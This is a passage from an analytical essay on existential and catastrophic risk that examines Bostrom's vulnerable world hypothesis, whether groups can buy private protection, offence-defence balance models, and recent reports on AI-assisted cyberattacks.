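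The hundred-holder formula fits the other two types less well. In "worse global warming", the climate is so sensitive to emissions that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C. Vast numbers of people each gain by contributing slightly to the disaster, and none of them causes it alone. In "surprising strangelets", a technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people would overlook, such as a physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. A milder miscalculation actually happened in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, when scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

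### What counts as devastation

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. This is far worse than anything in modern history. A death toll of 15% is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

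If such an event killed 15% of the world's eight billion people, 6.8 billion would survive. A group with a tenth of the world's population could all be among the survivors, even without good defences, if the attacks happened elsewhere. World GDP could also halve for a decade without most people dying anywhere. The hypothesis therefore doesn't show that a well-defended minority would die. Bostrom didn't need to show this, because he wanted to know whether the harm could justify drastic surveillance and global governance, and a disaster well short of extinction is enough for that.

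The threshold describes a single event, but a vulnerability that stays open could lead to many. If fourteen successive events each killed 15% of the people then alive, only about a tenth of the population would be left. A minority would have to withstand the whole series, probably while the economy that supplied it was collapsing. That is a serious danger, but the outcome would depend on how good its defences were, which the hypothesis does not cover.

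Bostrom also defines an existential version, in which technology leads by default to the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to the permanent loss of its potential. This is much closer to a catastrophe that nobody can escape, but only extinction would necessarily kill the careful minority. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and people could live through that in reasonable safety.

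He considers it an open question whether the main hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Whether small groups have become more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes. Many people in technology say that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computers, but he has yet to see a data series that shows this for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per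 dollar, and heavy weapons need large support teams.

If lethality per dollar is constant, the case against measuring danger by resources is weaker. A group with 0.01% of the world's wealth could then do only about 0.01% of the damage, and if the owners of 99% posed no danger, they would have little to fear from the rest. But attackers don't always pay the full price of a weapon. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that thieves do not pay for a weapon's development. With a contagious pathogen, the damage could be completely unrelated to the attacker's spending, because victims spread it at no cost to the attacker.

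Past damage may also be a poor guide to weapons that nobody has discovered. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls simple, immensely destructive technologies that are almost impossible to govern "recipes for ruin". He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But someone with a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide. The fire could then sweep across the planet, even though there was no earlier fire damage on record. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

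Nielsen argues that there could be an easy recipe for ruin that chance has never produced, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, even over billions of years, while someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. This is a good reply to the claim that such recipes cannot exist, but it gives no reason to think they do.

Nielsen admits that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make our destruction nearly inevitable, even under present governance. In his 2026 essay he treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, and says he finds it very likely that superintelligent AI would discover recipes for ruin. He also says that people's intuitions on this depend heavily on their professional backgrounds, which should make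 everyone, including him, less confident in their views.

### Whether anyone would want to

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people want power over others and would compete for dangerous weapons to get it. He accepts that few people want to destroy the world, and that the authorities could perhaps keep track of those who do. His best-known example of people who did want an apocalypse is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Its leaders ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and its attacks killed dozens. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people.

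The gap between four million and a few dozen shows how much harder it is to carry out an attack than to want one. It supports a low value of p for groups like Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence such groups have lacked. He thinks developers' safeguards would give only temporary protection, because others can remove them or build systems without them.

Christiano, who also wrote the strategy-stealing essay, had reached a similar view about coordination some years earlier. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he argued that solving the problem of controlling AI is just "delaying the inevitable" with respect to the need for global coordination, though he still thought solving it was valuable.

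### The price of control

Bostrom's general remedy is extremely effective policing within states combined with strong global governance between them. He illustrates how far the policing might go with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears around their neck a device with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings for signs of an attack. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

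Bostrom says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh them. He does mention that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government could become a single point of failure. Hanson thinks this is not enough, because someone who looks for new benefits of governance should look just as hard for new dangers. He also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme scenarios favour stronger governance and others favour weaker governance, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other.

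As a rough guide, the hundred-holder model implies that a central authority that removed all 100 risks would improve the chance of survival as long as its own yearly chance of causing an equally bad disaster was below 9.5%. That limit seems lenient because the model starts from a very dangerous situation. With Sotos's 10,000 holders and a one-in-ten-million risk for each, the authority's own risk would have to be below 0.1% a year, and it would be hard to show that any government was that reliable. An oppressive world government might also last long after the original danger had passed.

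In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state might not reduce existential risk and could even increase it. Nielsen hopes for surveillance that protects people's freedom by design, for example through encryption that lets companies screen DNA orders without exposing everything about the orders. He says current understanding is not enough to build such a system in general.

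### How a vulnerability could close

Protective technology could address the danger without a world government. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the means of destruction and closes when preventing unacceptable damage becomes reasonably affordable. He therefore favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. Tabarrok is more optimistic about progress in general and argues that broad, fast technological development can lower the chance of drawing a black ball.

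In the model, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on how long the hundred holders have their weapons before a defence that stops every attack arrives. The chance is 90.5% if the defence takes one year, 74% if it takes three, and 36.8% if it takes ten.

Nielsen thinks the best argument against alarm is that societies have usually closed such gaps in time by allowing innovation and dealing with problems as they arise. The Montreal Protocol, for example, phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term but doubts that institutions could keep up if AI greatly accelerated discovery. Ozone depletion is also not a very close parallel, because the damage built up gradually and nobody was trying to cause it.

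Sotos gives several reasons why defences might come too late. Vulnerabilities may appear one after another, each requiring its own defence, and ten one-year gaps in protection are as dangerous as one ten-year gap. A defence also protects people only once it is in use. Unless people have already been vaccinated, someone must detect and identify a new pathogen, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Governments must also make correct and timely decisions about using it. Some attacks may have no possible defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

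These obstacles are most serious for defences that have to be designed after an attack has begun. Fire safety measures, such as safer materials and early detection systems, don't require anyone to know in advance who will start a fire or how. Nielsen notes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. Similar measures against disease, such as air filtration, might work against pathogens that nobody has yet identified. They would first protect the buildings that have them, so a rich group could be protected years before the rest of the world.

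## Which kinds of protection a group can buy for itself

Whether protection from a pathogen is excludable depends on the kind of protection. An air filter protects the people in the building, while closing a leaky laboratory protects everyone. We therefore have to consider separately prevention at source, shielding, and recovery capacity, meaning survivors' ability to restore food, health and order.

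Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) make a similar division in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. If c, g and e are the chances that a danger gets past each layer in turn, the chance of extinction is c × g × e. Halving any one of these chances halves the total, so they advise asking which one can be halved the most times for the same money.

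The layers of prevention, response and resilience are meant to protect humanity as a whole rather than any one group. Containing an outbreak while it is small counts as response, but like prevention, it benefits everyone who has not yet caught the disease. Resilience succeeds if a few people survive anywhere, so a submarine crew might save the species even if everyone in the group that took precautions died.

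Preventing a catastrophe at its source is a public good as long as nobody can direct the harm at particular groups. A country can gain some safety from war by signing a non-aggression pact that does nothing for its neighbours, but no pact can exempt it from a contagious disease.

Shielding is mostly excludable and often rival, since a mask or a place in a shelter protects one person at a time. Recovery capacity is more mixed. Stored grain is rival, and its owner can keep it from others only while somebody guards it, which may be hard when the neighbours are starving. Knowledge of how to restart a power station is non-rival, and survivors might share it freely.

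Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that firms and nations can gain an advantage by preparing to withstand and recover from AI accidents, including those that other people cause. A country that gets advanced AI later than its rivals might overtake them if accidents cost it less, and Jackson expects this to matter more if accidents spread easily. But most of the accidents Jackson considers would cost between millions and billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe. The argument works well for frequent, moderate harm, from which a country can recover with the help of an intact world economy, but it is much weaker for an event that ruins that economy.

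### What a shield is worth

Suppose that catastrophes arrive at random, that H is the number expected over some period, and that a group survives each one with probability d. The expected number that kill the group is then H × (1 − d), and the chance that none does is

group's chance of survival = exp(−H × (1 − d))

The hundred holders in the earlier model give an H of 1 over ten years.

| Chance of surviving each catastrophe (d) | H = 0.1 | H = 1 | H = 5 |
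|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 95.1% | 60.7% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 60.7% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

When H is 1, a shield that blocks 90% of the danger (d = 0.9) raises the group's chance of survival from 37% to 90%. Without a shield, ninety of the hundred holders would have to become perfectly safe to achieve the same result. The chance of survival depends only on H × (1 − d), so the group gains as much from blocking 90% of the danger to itself as from removing 90% of the danger from the world.

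This is the best case for private protection. Removing a tenth of the world's danger raises everyone's chance of survival by only about four percentage points, and a shield that worked one time in ten would raise the group's own chance by the same amount. Prevention would also help billions of other people, but a group that cared only about itself would choose prevention only if it cost less than a shield that poor.

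The formula understates the group's chance of survival if the first catastrophe would kill everyone outside the shield, including anyone who might cause a second. The group would then have to survive only one catastrophe. With a 90% shield, its chance would be 93.7% instead of 90.5% when H is 1, and 90.1% instead of 60.7% when H is 5.

### Why a shield may get worse

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that d stays the same. Suppose a group uses up its filters and loses some of its doctors, so that its chance of survival falls from 90% in the first catastrophe to 70% in the second and 30% in the third. Its chance of surviving all three is about 19%, compared with 73% if d had stayed at 90%.

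Most protections also depend on the outside world for supplies. Filters need replacing, and a new vaccine needs a factory and its suppliers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. Their example of compound failure is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the airport where they collided, and the congestion kept taxiing planes off their separate routes. They also warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, since the power cut could make it inaccessible.

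Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a catastrophe could directly kill everyone. It could be everywhere at once, like a toxin spread through the atmosphere; people could carry it with them, like a disease with a long incubation period; or somebody could deliberately try to reach every survivor. A group that isolates itself might be well protected against the disease, but a deliberate attacker could anticipate the plan and look for the people hiding.

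Airport security is a mild example. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes how hijackers got round the metal detectors that airports installed in 1973. Some smuggled plastic guns on board, and others, around the start of the 1980s, threatened to set fire to liquids they had carried on in bottles. Similarly, a group that tested its shelter against natural diseases might find that d was 90% for those but 20% for a pathogen designed to get in. With H at 1 and d at 20%, its chance of survival would be 45%.

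### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished "self-protection", which lowers the probability of a loss, from "self-insurance", which lowers its size. *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods* (Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt, 2010) illustrates the difference with a homeowner who fears burglary. An alarm makes a burglary less likely, and a safe limits what the burglar can take.

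Measures that reduce the chance of a loss and measures that reduce its size can each be either private or public goods. Police patrols lower the chance of crime for a whole district, and a public ambulance service lowers the harm from accidents. We therefore can't tell who benefits from a measure just by knowing whether it reduces the chance or the size of a loss. An airtight door doesn't change the world's chance of a pandemic, but it lowers the chance that the disease reaches the people behind it. For them, the door is a form of self-protection from which they can exclude others.

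Lohse and colleagues show that people who are more averse to risk want more self-insurance, but not necessarily more self-protection. Suppose someone with 100 could lose 50, and can pay 10 for self-protection that reduces the chance of the loss from 50% to 30%. If the loss happens anyway, they have 40 left instead of 50. A very cautious person might refuse to pay because it makes the worst outcome worse.

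This reason for refusing no longer applies if the loss is death and the money would be useless afterwards. Cook and Graham observed in 1977 that Ehrlich and Becker had dealt with things that have a market value, and that no similar theory existed for irreplaceable things. Although a stockpile can replace a lost harvest, no payment can restore a group that has died out, so self-insurance against extinction helps only if it keeps somebody alive.

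*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries, which usually cannot buy insurance on a market. Its example is an island that floods every second year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. To have 100 pounds of food stored for each flood, the islanders must set aside 100 pounds each dry year if they have no dikes, 20 with the lower dikes, and 10 with the higher ones. Prevention therefore reduces the amount they must save each dry year for recovery.

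Problems can arise when separate parts of government manage the dikes and the food stores. If the stores fully make up for every flood, the officials in charge of dikes may see no reason to build them, because floods no longer seem to do any net harm. Dikes would save money in the food budget, but other officials manage that budget. Ihori and McGuire conclude that, without proper coordination, self-insurance will completely replace self-protection. Real governments are probably not that blind, but a careful group with good shelters could make the same mistake about prevention. Outsiders would then lose the benefit of the prevention the group would otherwise have paid for.

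### Vaccines, patches, shelters and warnings

Some kinds of protection are partly private and partly public. A dose of vaccine is excludable and rival, but vaccinated people may be less likely to infect others. For example, suppose each person infected with a disease passes it to three others in a population with no immunity, and a vaccine completely prevents infection in 90% of the people who take it. If the careful group makes up a tenth of a population that mixes evenly, and only its members are vaccinated, nine in ten of them are safe. Everyone else gains little, because each early case still infects an average of 2.73 people instead of 3, so the epidemic still grows.

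The same group could skip its vaccinations if slightly more than two thirds of the whole population were already immune, because each case would then infect fewer than one other person on average. Heal and Kunreuther point out that a person's incentive to get vaccinated depends on what others do. A vaccine is most valuable to the person who gets it when few other people have it. If it prevents illness without reducing transmission, nearly all its benefit goes to the person vaccinated.

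A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, so it is non-rival. Its discoverer can keep it secret, at least for a time, and Blomquist and colleagues note that countries might keep AI safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make everyone safer. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so sharing a patch may put people who are slow to install it in more danger than before. A careful group can make itself safer by installing the patch quickly, but it would still suffer if an attack shut down a power company that had not installed it.

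A sealed shelter is the clearest private good of the four, because its owners can keep others out and each extra person uses air, food and space. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report a debate about whether building more shelters would do much to prevent extinction. One argument against is that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already make it likely that somebody would survive. That objection is reasonable for a charity trying to save the species, but it doesn't apply to a group trying to save its own members, who are not among those likely survivors.

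A warning is non-rival as information, since hearing it doesn't make it less true for anyone else. But a country that detects an outbreak can keep quiet and close its borders first. It might have a selfish reason to do so if a public warning would start a rush for the masks it needs. If cases double every three days, a government that responds 15 days late faces 32 times as many cases.

A group cannot produce much early warning of outbreaks at home. An outbreak on another continent first shows up in clinics there, so the group needs local doctors to test patients and local officials to report the results. It can pay for laboratories abroad, but these will probably warn the host country too. The group can keep a warning private, but it is hard to build a good warning system that way.

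### Threatening to retaliate

A group could also try to protect itself by threatening to retaliate against anyone who harms it. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, summarises deterrence theory as the idea that a defender prevents an attack by making a clear and credible threat, so that the attacker expects to lose more than it gains. This protection is excludable when the attacker can choose a victim, because a country can promise to retaliate only for attacks on itself and its allies. If the weapon would hit everyone, the same threat protects everyone, because the attacker cannot spare the country that made the threat without also sparing outsiders.

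*Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* lists several reasons why threats of retaliation may fail against terrorists. Terrorists are hard to find, some are willing to die, and some want retaliation because it helps them win support. A threat also gives people no reason to hold back if they expect the defender to destroy them anyway, as members of al-Qaeda could expect of the United States.

Retaliation can also provoke further attacks. In April 1986, the United States bombed Libya after a bombing at a West Berlin discotheque that Libya had allegedly supported. Britain provided air bases for the raid. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months, then returned to their earlier average within about a year. This is evidence of a short-lived backlash, but it cannot show how many later attacks the raid may have discouraged.

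Wilner thinks that pessimists about deterring terrorists go too far because they mistakenly see terrorist groups as irrational, suicidal and without leaders or territory. His correction is fair for groups that have something to lose, but no punishment would stop the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". If one of them could kill everyone, deterring most attackers would not be enough.

Accidents also limit how much protection threats can provide. If half of an H of 1 came from accidents, a threat that stopped every deliberate attack would raise the chance of survival for people without shields from 37% to only 61%. Laws that punish carelessness could reduce the risk from accidents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree that the prospect of blame is an important reason to avoid causing danger, but warn that it also tempts people to hide their mistakes. A laboratory that fears ruin might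 conceal a leak while others could still contain it.

### Moving the attack elsewhere

A well-guarded target can be safer partly because attackers choose a different one. When airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell steeply, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose over the next three years. As the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, attacks on embassy grounds became less common, while attacks on diplomats elsewhere increased. Terrorism also moved from rich countries to poorer ones after security improved following the September 11, 2001 attacks. Other factors may explain part of each change, but the pattern is what one would expect if attackers look for easier targets.

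Bandyopadhyay and Sandler model this with two countries, A and B, and one terrorist group. The governments act first. Each can spend on defence, which reduces the damage that a given effort by the group does at home, or on pursuing the group, which reduces its resources for attacking anyone. The group then divides its remaining resources so that it would gain nothing by moving a little of them from one country to the other.

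Suppose the group has 100 units of resources, wants to do as much total damage as possible, and does damage in each country equal to the square root of the units it spends there.

| Choice made by the governments | Units spent on A and B | Damage in A | Damage in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| A buys defences that halve damage | 20 and 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Both buy those defences | 50 and 50 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
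| A halves the group's resources instead | 25 and 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Country A does best by defending itself, partly because this shifts some of the danger to country B. B then has more reason to buy defences too, and A loses some of its advantage when B does so. If pursuing the group costs the same as defence, A will prefer defence even though pursuit would reduce the total damage slightly more. Pursuit is a public good because it makes both countries safer, whichever one pays. Defence is excludable, and it is worse than rival because it harms the neighbour.

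Deflection requires an attacker who chooses between targets. Someone who releases a contagious pathogen to kill as many people as possible has no reason to compare A with B, and a laboratory leak involves no choice at all. In those cases A's defences would still halve its damage, from 7.1 to 3.5, but deflection would not reduce it further to 2.2. The success of guarded airports and embassies therefore makes private defence look better than it would be against harm that reaches everyone. If an attacker wants no survivors, defences could even attract attacks, because the best-defended group would be the one that still needed attacking.

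### The premises that survive

The argument's second premise, that prevention benefits everyone whether or not they paid, holds up well for harm that nobody can direct at particular people. The third premise, that private shielding is weak or costly, depends on how much protection shielding gives and how much it costs, not on whether it is excludable. Shielding is excludable, since a group can own a shelter or a stock of vaccine and keep other people out, but it may still not protect the group enough.

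The more dangerous everyone else is, the better a group's protection must be. To have a 90% chance of surviving the period, a group needs d to be about 89.5% if H is 1, 97.9% if H is 5, and 98.9% if H is 10. The group can spend its wealth to raise d, but H depends mostly on people it does not control. If they become ten times as dangerous, the group must cut its chance of dying in each catastrophe to a tenth of what it was to stay as safe as before.

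## How much defence an attack demands

The cost of surviving an attack depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. If one dollar of defence stops ten dollars of attack, a group with a tenth of the world's wealth has little to fear from much smaller enemies. But if stopping one dollar of attack takes ten dollars of defence, a far poorer enemy can destroy that group.

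### Measuring the balance

Military writers often state the balance between attack and defence as a single ratio. In an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, a state must spend $3 million to attack successfully when its opponent spends $1 million on defence, so the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. They start instead from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives an attacker's expected success when the attacker spends A and the defender spends D. Success could mean the chance of winning, the area captured or the number of computers broken into.

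They then define a ratio-for-success:

R = defender's spending ÷ least attacking spending that succeeds

A higher R means that attacking is easier. In their definition R can change as the defender spends more, but a fixed value is the simplest place to start. If R is 10, an attacker with 0.5% of the world's resources beats any defender who spends less than 5% of those resources on defence. A group with 2% of the world's resources therefore cannot hold out even if it spends everything it has, while a group with 20% can hold out but must spend a quarter of its wealth on defence.

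| Group's share of world resources | Part of its wealth needed if R = 0.1 | If R = 1 | If R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 25% | More than it has |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |

Safety in this example has a threshold. A group that spends 4.9% of the world's resources on defence is no safer than one that spends nothing, and a group that spends 5.1% is as safe as one that spends 15%. Wealth still matters a great deal, but a group with a tenth of the wealth gets either all of the safety or none of it, rather than a tenth, depending on R and on how much the attacker can spend.

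The example also assumes that every group needs the same amount of defence, whatever its size. This is reasonable for developing a vaccine, which costs about the same for a small country as for a large one, but less so for masks and air filters. Suppose that protecting one person from a pathogen costs $2,000, however much the attacker spent on making it. Protecting ten million people then costs $20 billion, and protecting a billion costs $2 trillion. Whether a group can afford this depends on its wealth per person, so a small rich group could be better placed than a large one with far more total wealth.

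### Winning a share and staying alive

Economists often model conflict with a gentler contest function, named after Gordon Tullock, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. There is no threshold, and every extra dollar helps a little. A side that spends $10 against $90 wins the prize 10% of the time. If there are many small prizes, it wins about a tenth of them, which is roughly what a group with a tenth of the resources would get under the strategy-stealing assumption.

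A more general version raises each side's spending to a power m, which measures how decisive an advantage in spending is:

defender's chance of winning = D^m / (D^m + A^m)

When m is 1, this is the simple contest. A defender who spends 10 against 90 wins 25% of the time if m is 0.5, but only 1.2% of the time if m is 2. As m grows, the contest approaches the threshold case, in which the bigger spender always wins.

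Even without a threshold, this kind of contest is dangerous for a group that has to win every time because a single loss would destroy it. In the simple contest, a group that outspends each attacker nine to one has a 90% chance of surviving any one attack, but only a 35% chance of surviving ten. To have a 90% chance of surviving all ten, it must outspend each attacker by about 94 to one.

The poorer side in a conflict often does better than its resources suggest. The economist Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that this is because poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Their output goes into a common pot, and the fighting determines how they split it. Heley (2022) implemented the model in software, also under the title *The Paradox of Power*.

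Suppose one side has 90 units of resources, the other has 10, the pot is the sum of what they produce, and m is 1. The poorer side does best by putting all 10 units into fighting, because it gains more by seizing part of its rival's output than by adding to the pot. The richer side's best reply is to put about 22 units into fighting and produce with the other 68. The poorer side then gets 32% of the pot, or about 22 units, more than twice what it started with.

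Hirshleifer found that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough. In this example, the poorer side's share of the pot falls to 10% if m, the decisiveness of conflict, is 3 and to 5% if m is 5.

The paradox of power helps a careful minority keep its share of a common pot, but it hurts a minority that wants protection from somebody even poorer. An attacker with 0.5% of the world's resources may be willing to spend all of it on one attack, while the defender also has to pay for schools and hospitals. With an R of 10, the defender would need 5% of the world's resources, but only 0.5% if the attacker had to spend nine tenths of its money feeding its members.

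A weak side can also give up. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) studied contests decided by the difference between the two sides' resources rather than their ratio, and found four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war. Submission may be sensible against a conqueror who wants taxes, but it offers no protection against an attacker who wants to kill everyone, or against a laboratory accident.

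### Gaps and saturation

R may change if both sides grow richer or get better tools, even if neither gains on the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a model of a ground invasion. In one version, a border has ten points where an attack could come, and at most one unit of force fits at each point. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. Since the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

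The attacker can send at most one unit to any point. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two or three units, 1.2 units get through. With four units each, 0.8 get through. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can send there.

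Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first stage gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation. At low levels of spending, growth in spending on both sides mostly helps the attacker send more force through weak points. At high levels, the defender has no weak points left to cover. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the line might have worked much better if both sides had had twice the resources. That is plausible, though a richer Germany might also have found a different plan.

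Their second model is about flaws in software that an attacker discovers before anyone has fixed them. In a simple version, a program has 100 flaws and each side finds each flaw with chance x, independently of the other side. An attacker can use a flaw that it finds and the defender misses, so

expected number of usable flaws = 100 × x × (1 − x)

About 9 flaws are usable when x is 0.1, 25 when x is 0.5, and 9 again when x is 0.9. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help attackers until each side can find half of them, and help defenders after that.

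One side may be better at searching than the other. If defenders find 90% of the flaws and attackers find 10%, attackers can use only one flaw in 100 on average. If the rates are reversed, they can use 81. The "defender" in this model is everyone with an interest in fixing the program, so a careful group benefits when strangers find and report flaws, but has to do the searching itself if nobody else does.

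Some of the model's assumptions favour the attacker and others favour the defender. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If they find exactly the same ones, nothing is left to exploit. But the model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add whenever they change the code, so a defender that finds 90% of this year's flaws still has to look for next year's.

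Saturation may also be impossible. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. If ten missiles arrive, two get through on average, and if a hundred arrive, twenty do. More spending on both sides always helps the attacker, unless the defender can fill the air with so many interceptors that no path is open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is practical, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think saturation is more plausible with swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

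They leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but the same question applies. A defender who needs a different vaccine for every possible pathogen probably cannot reach saturation, because there are far too many. Air filtration, which does not depend on identifying the pathogen, looks more promising because air can enter a building in only a limited number of ways.

### When one success is enough

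In the software example, nine flaws remain usable when both sides find 90% of them, and the attacker may need only one. If the flaws are independent, the chance that none is usable is less than one in ten thousand. It rises to 37% when both sides find 99% of the flaws, and to 90% when they find 99.9%. The average number of usable flaws starts to fall when x passes 0.5, but a defender who cannot tolerate a single breach is not safe until x is very close to 1.

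An attacker sometimes needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. A defender who makes attackers break through several layers can therefore tolerate some flaws in each, as long as no single flaw lets an attacker through all of them.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed contests in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. They found that the defender gains nothing if there are many fronts, even if defence has the advantage on each of them. Sometimes the defender's best choice is to surrender without spending anything.

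A ratio as bad as 10 could arise in the following way. By a traditional military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's force to break through at a given point. If the defender has to hold 30 equally important points, it can put only a thirtieth of its force at each one. The attacker then needs only about three thirtieths, or a tenth, of the defender's total force to break through at one point and win, even though the defender has a three-to-one advantage at every point.

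A group facing such odds might do better to spend its money on prevention, since surrender would not save it from an attacker who wanted to kill everyone. But the odds depend on what counts as losing. If the group has 30 separate settlements, the attacker needs only one success if all of them must survive, but 30 if one survivor is enough. Even if each settlement had only a 10% chance of surviving, independently of the others, there would be a 96% chance that at least one survived.

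### AI in cyberattack and defence

Computer security offers the best current evidence on how AI changes the balance, because attackers and defenders already use AI there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers in real software. If attackers and defenders each found 77% of all flaws, independently of each other, the toy model would leave attackers about 18 usable flaws out of 100. That is past the peak of 25, so further progress would help defenders. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the two sides may not have equally good tools.

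In November 2025 an AI developer reported that somebody had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. They could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall, partly because better detection also raises the number of recorded attacks. They noted that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, and that there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools. Attackers can use less reliable tools, as long as they work often enough.

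Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) show how quickly the situation changed later in the year. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior NCSC official warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably.

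In early November the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He also said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

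Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explained in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

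These findings fit the idea of gap exploitation quite well. Defenders were finding flaws at a record rate, while attackers were getting in through old weaknesses their victims had never fixed.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that models of the balance between attack and defence describe most companies poorly, because they assume that the defender notices the danger and responds. Many firms rely on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

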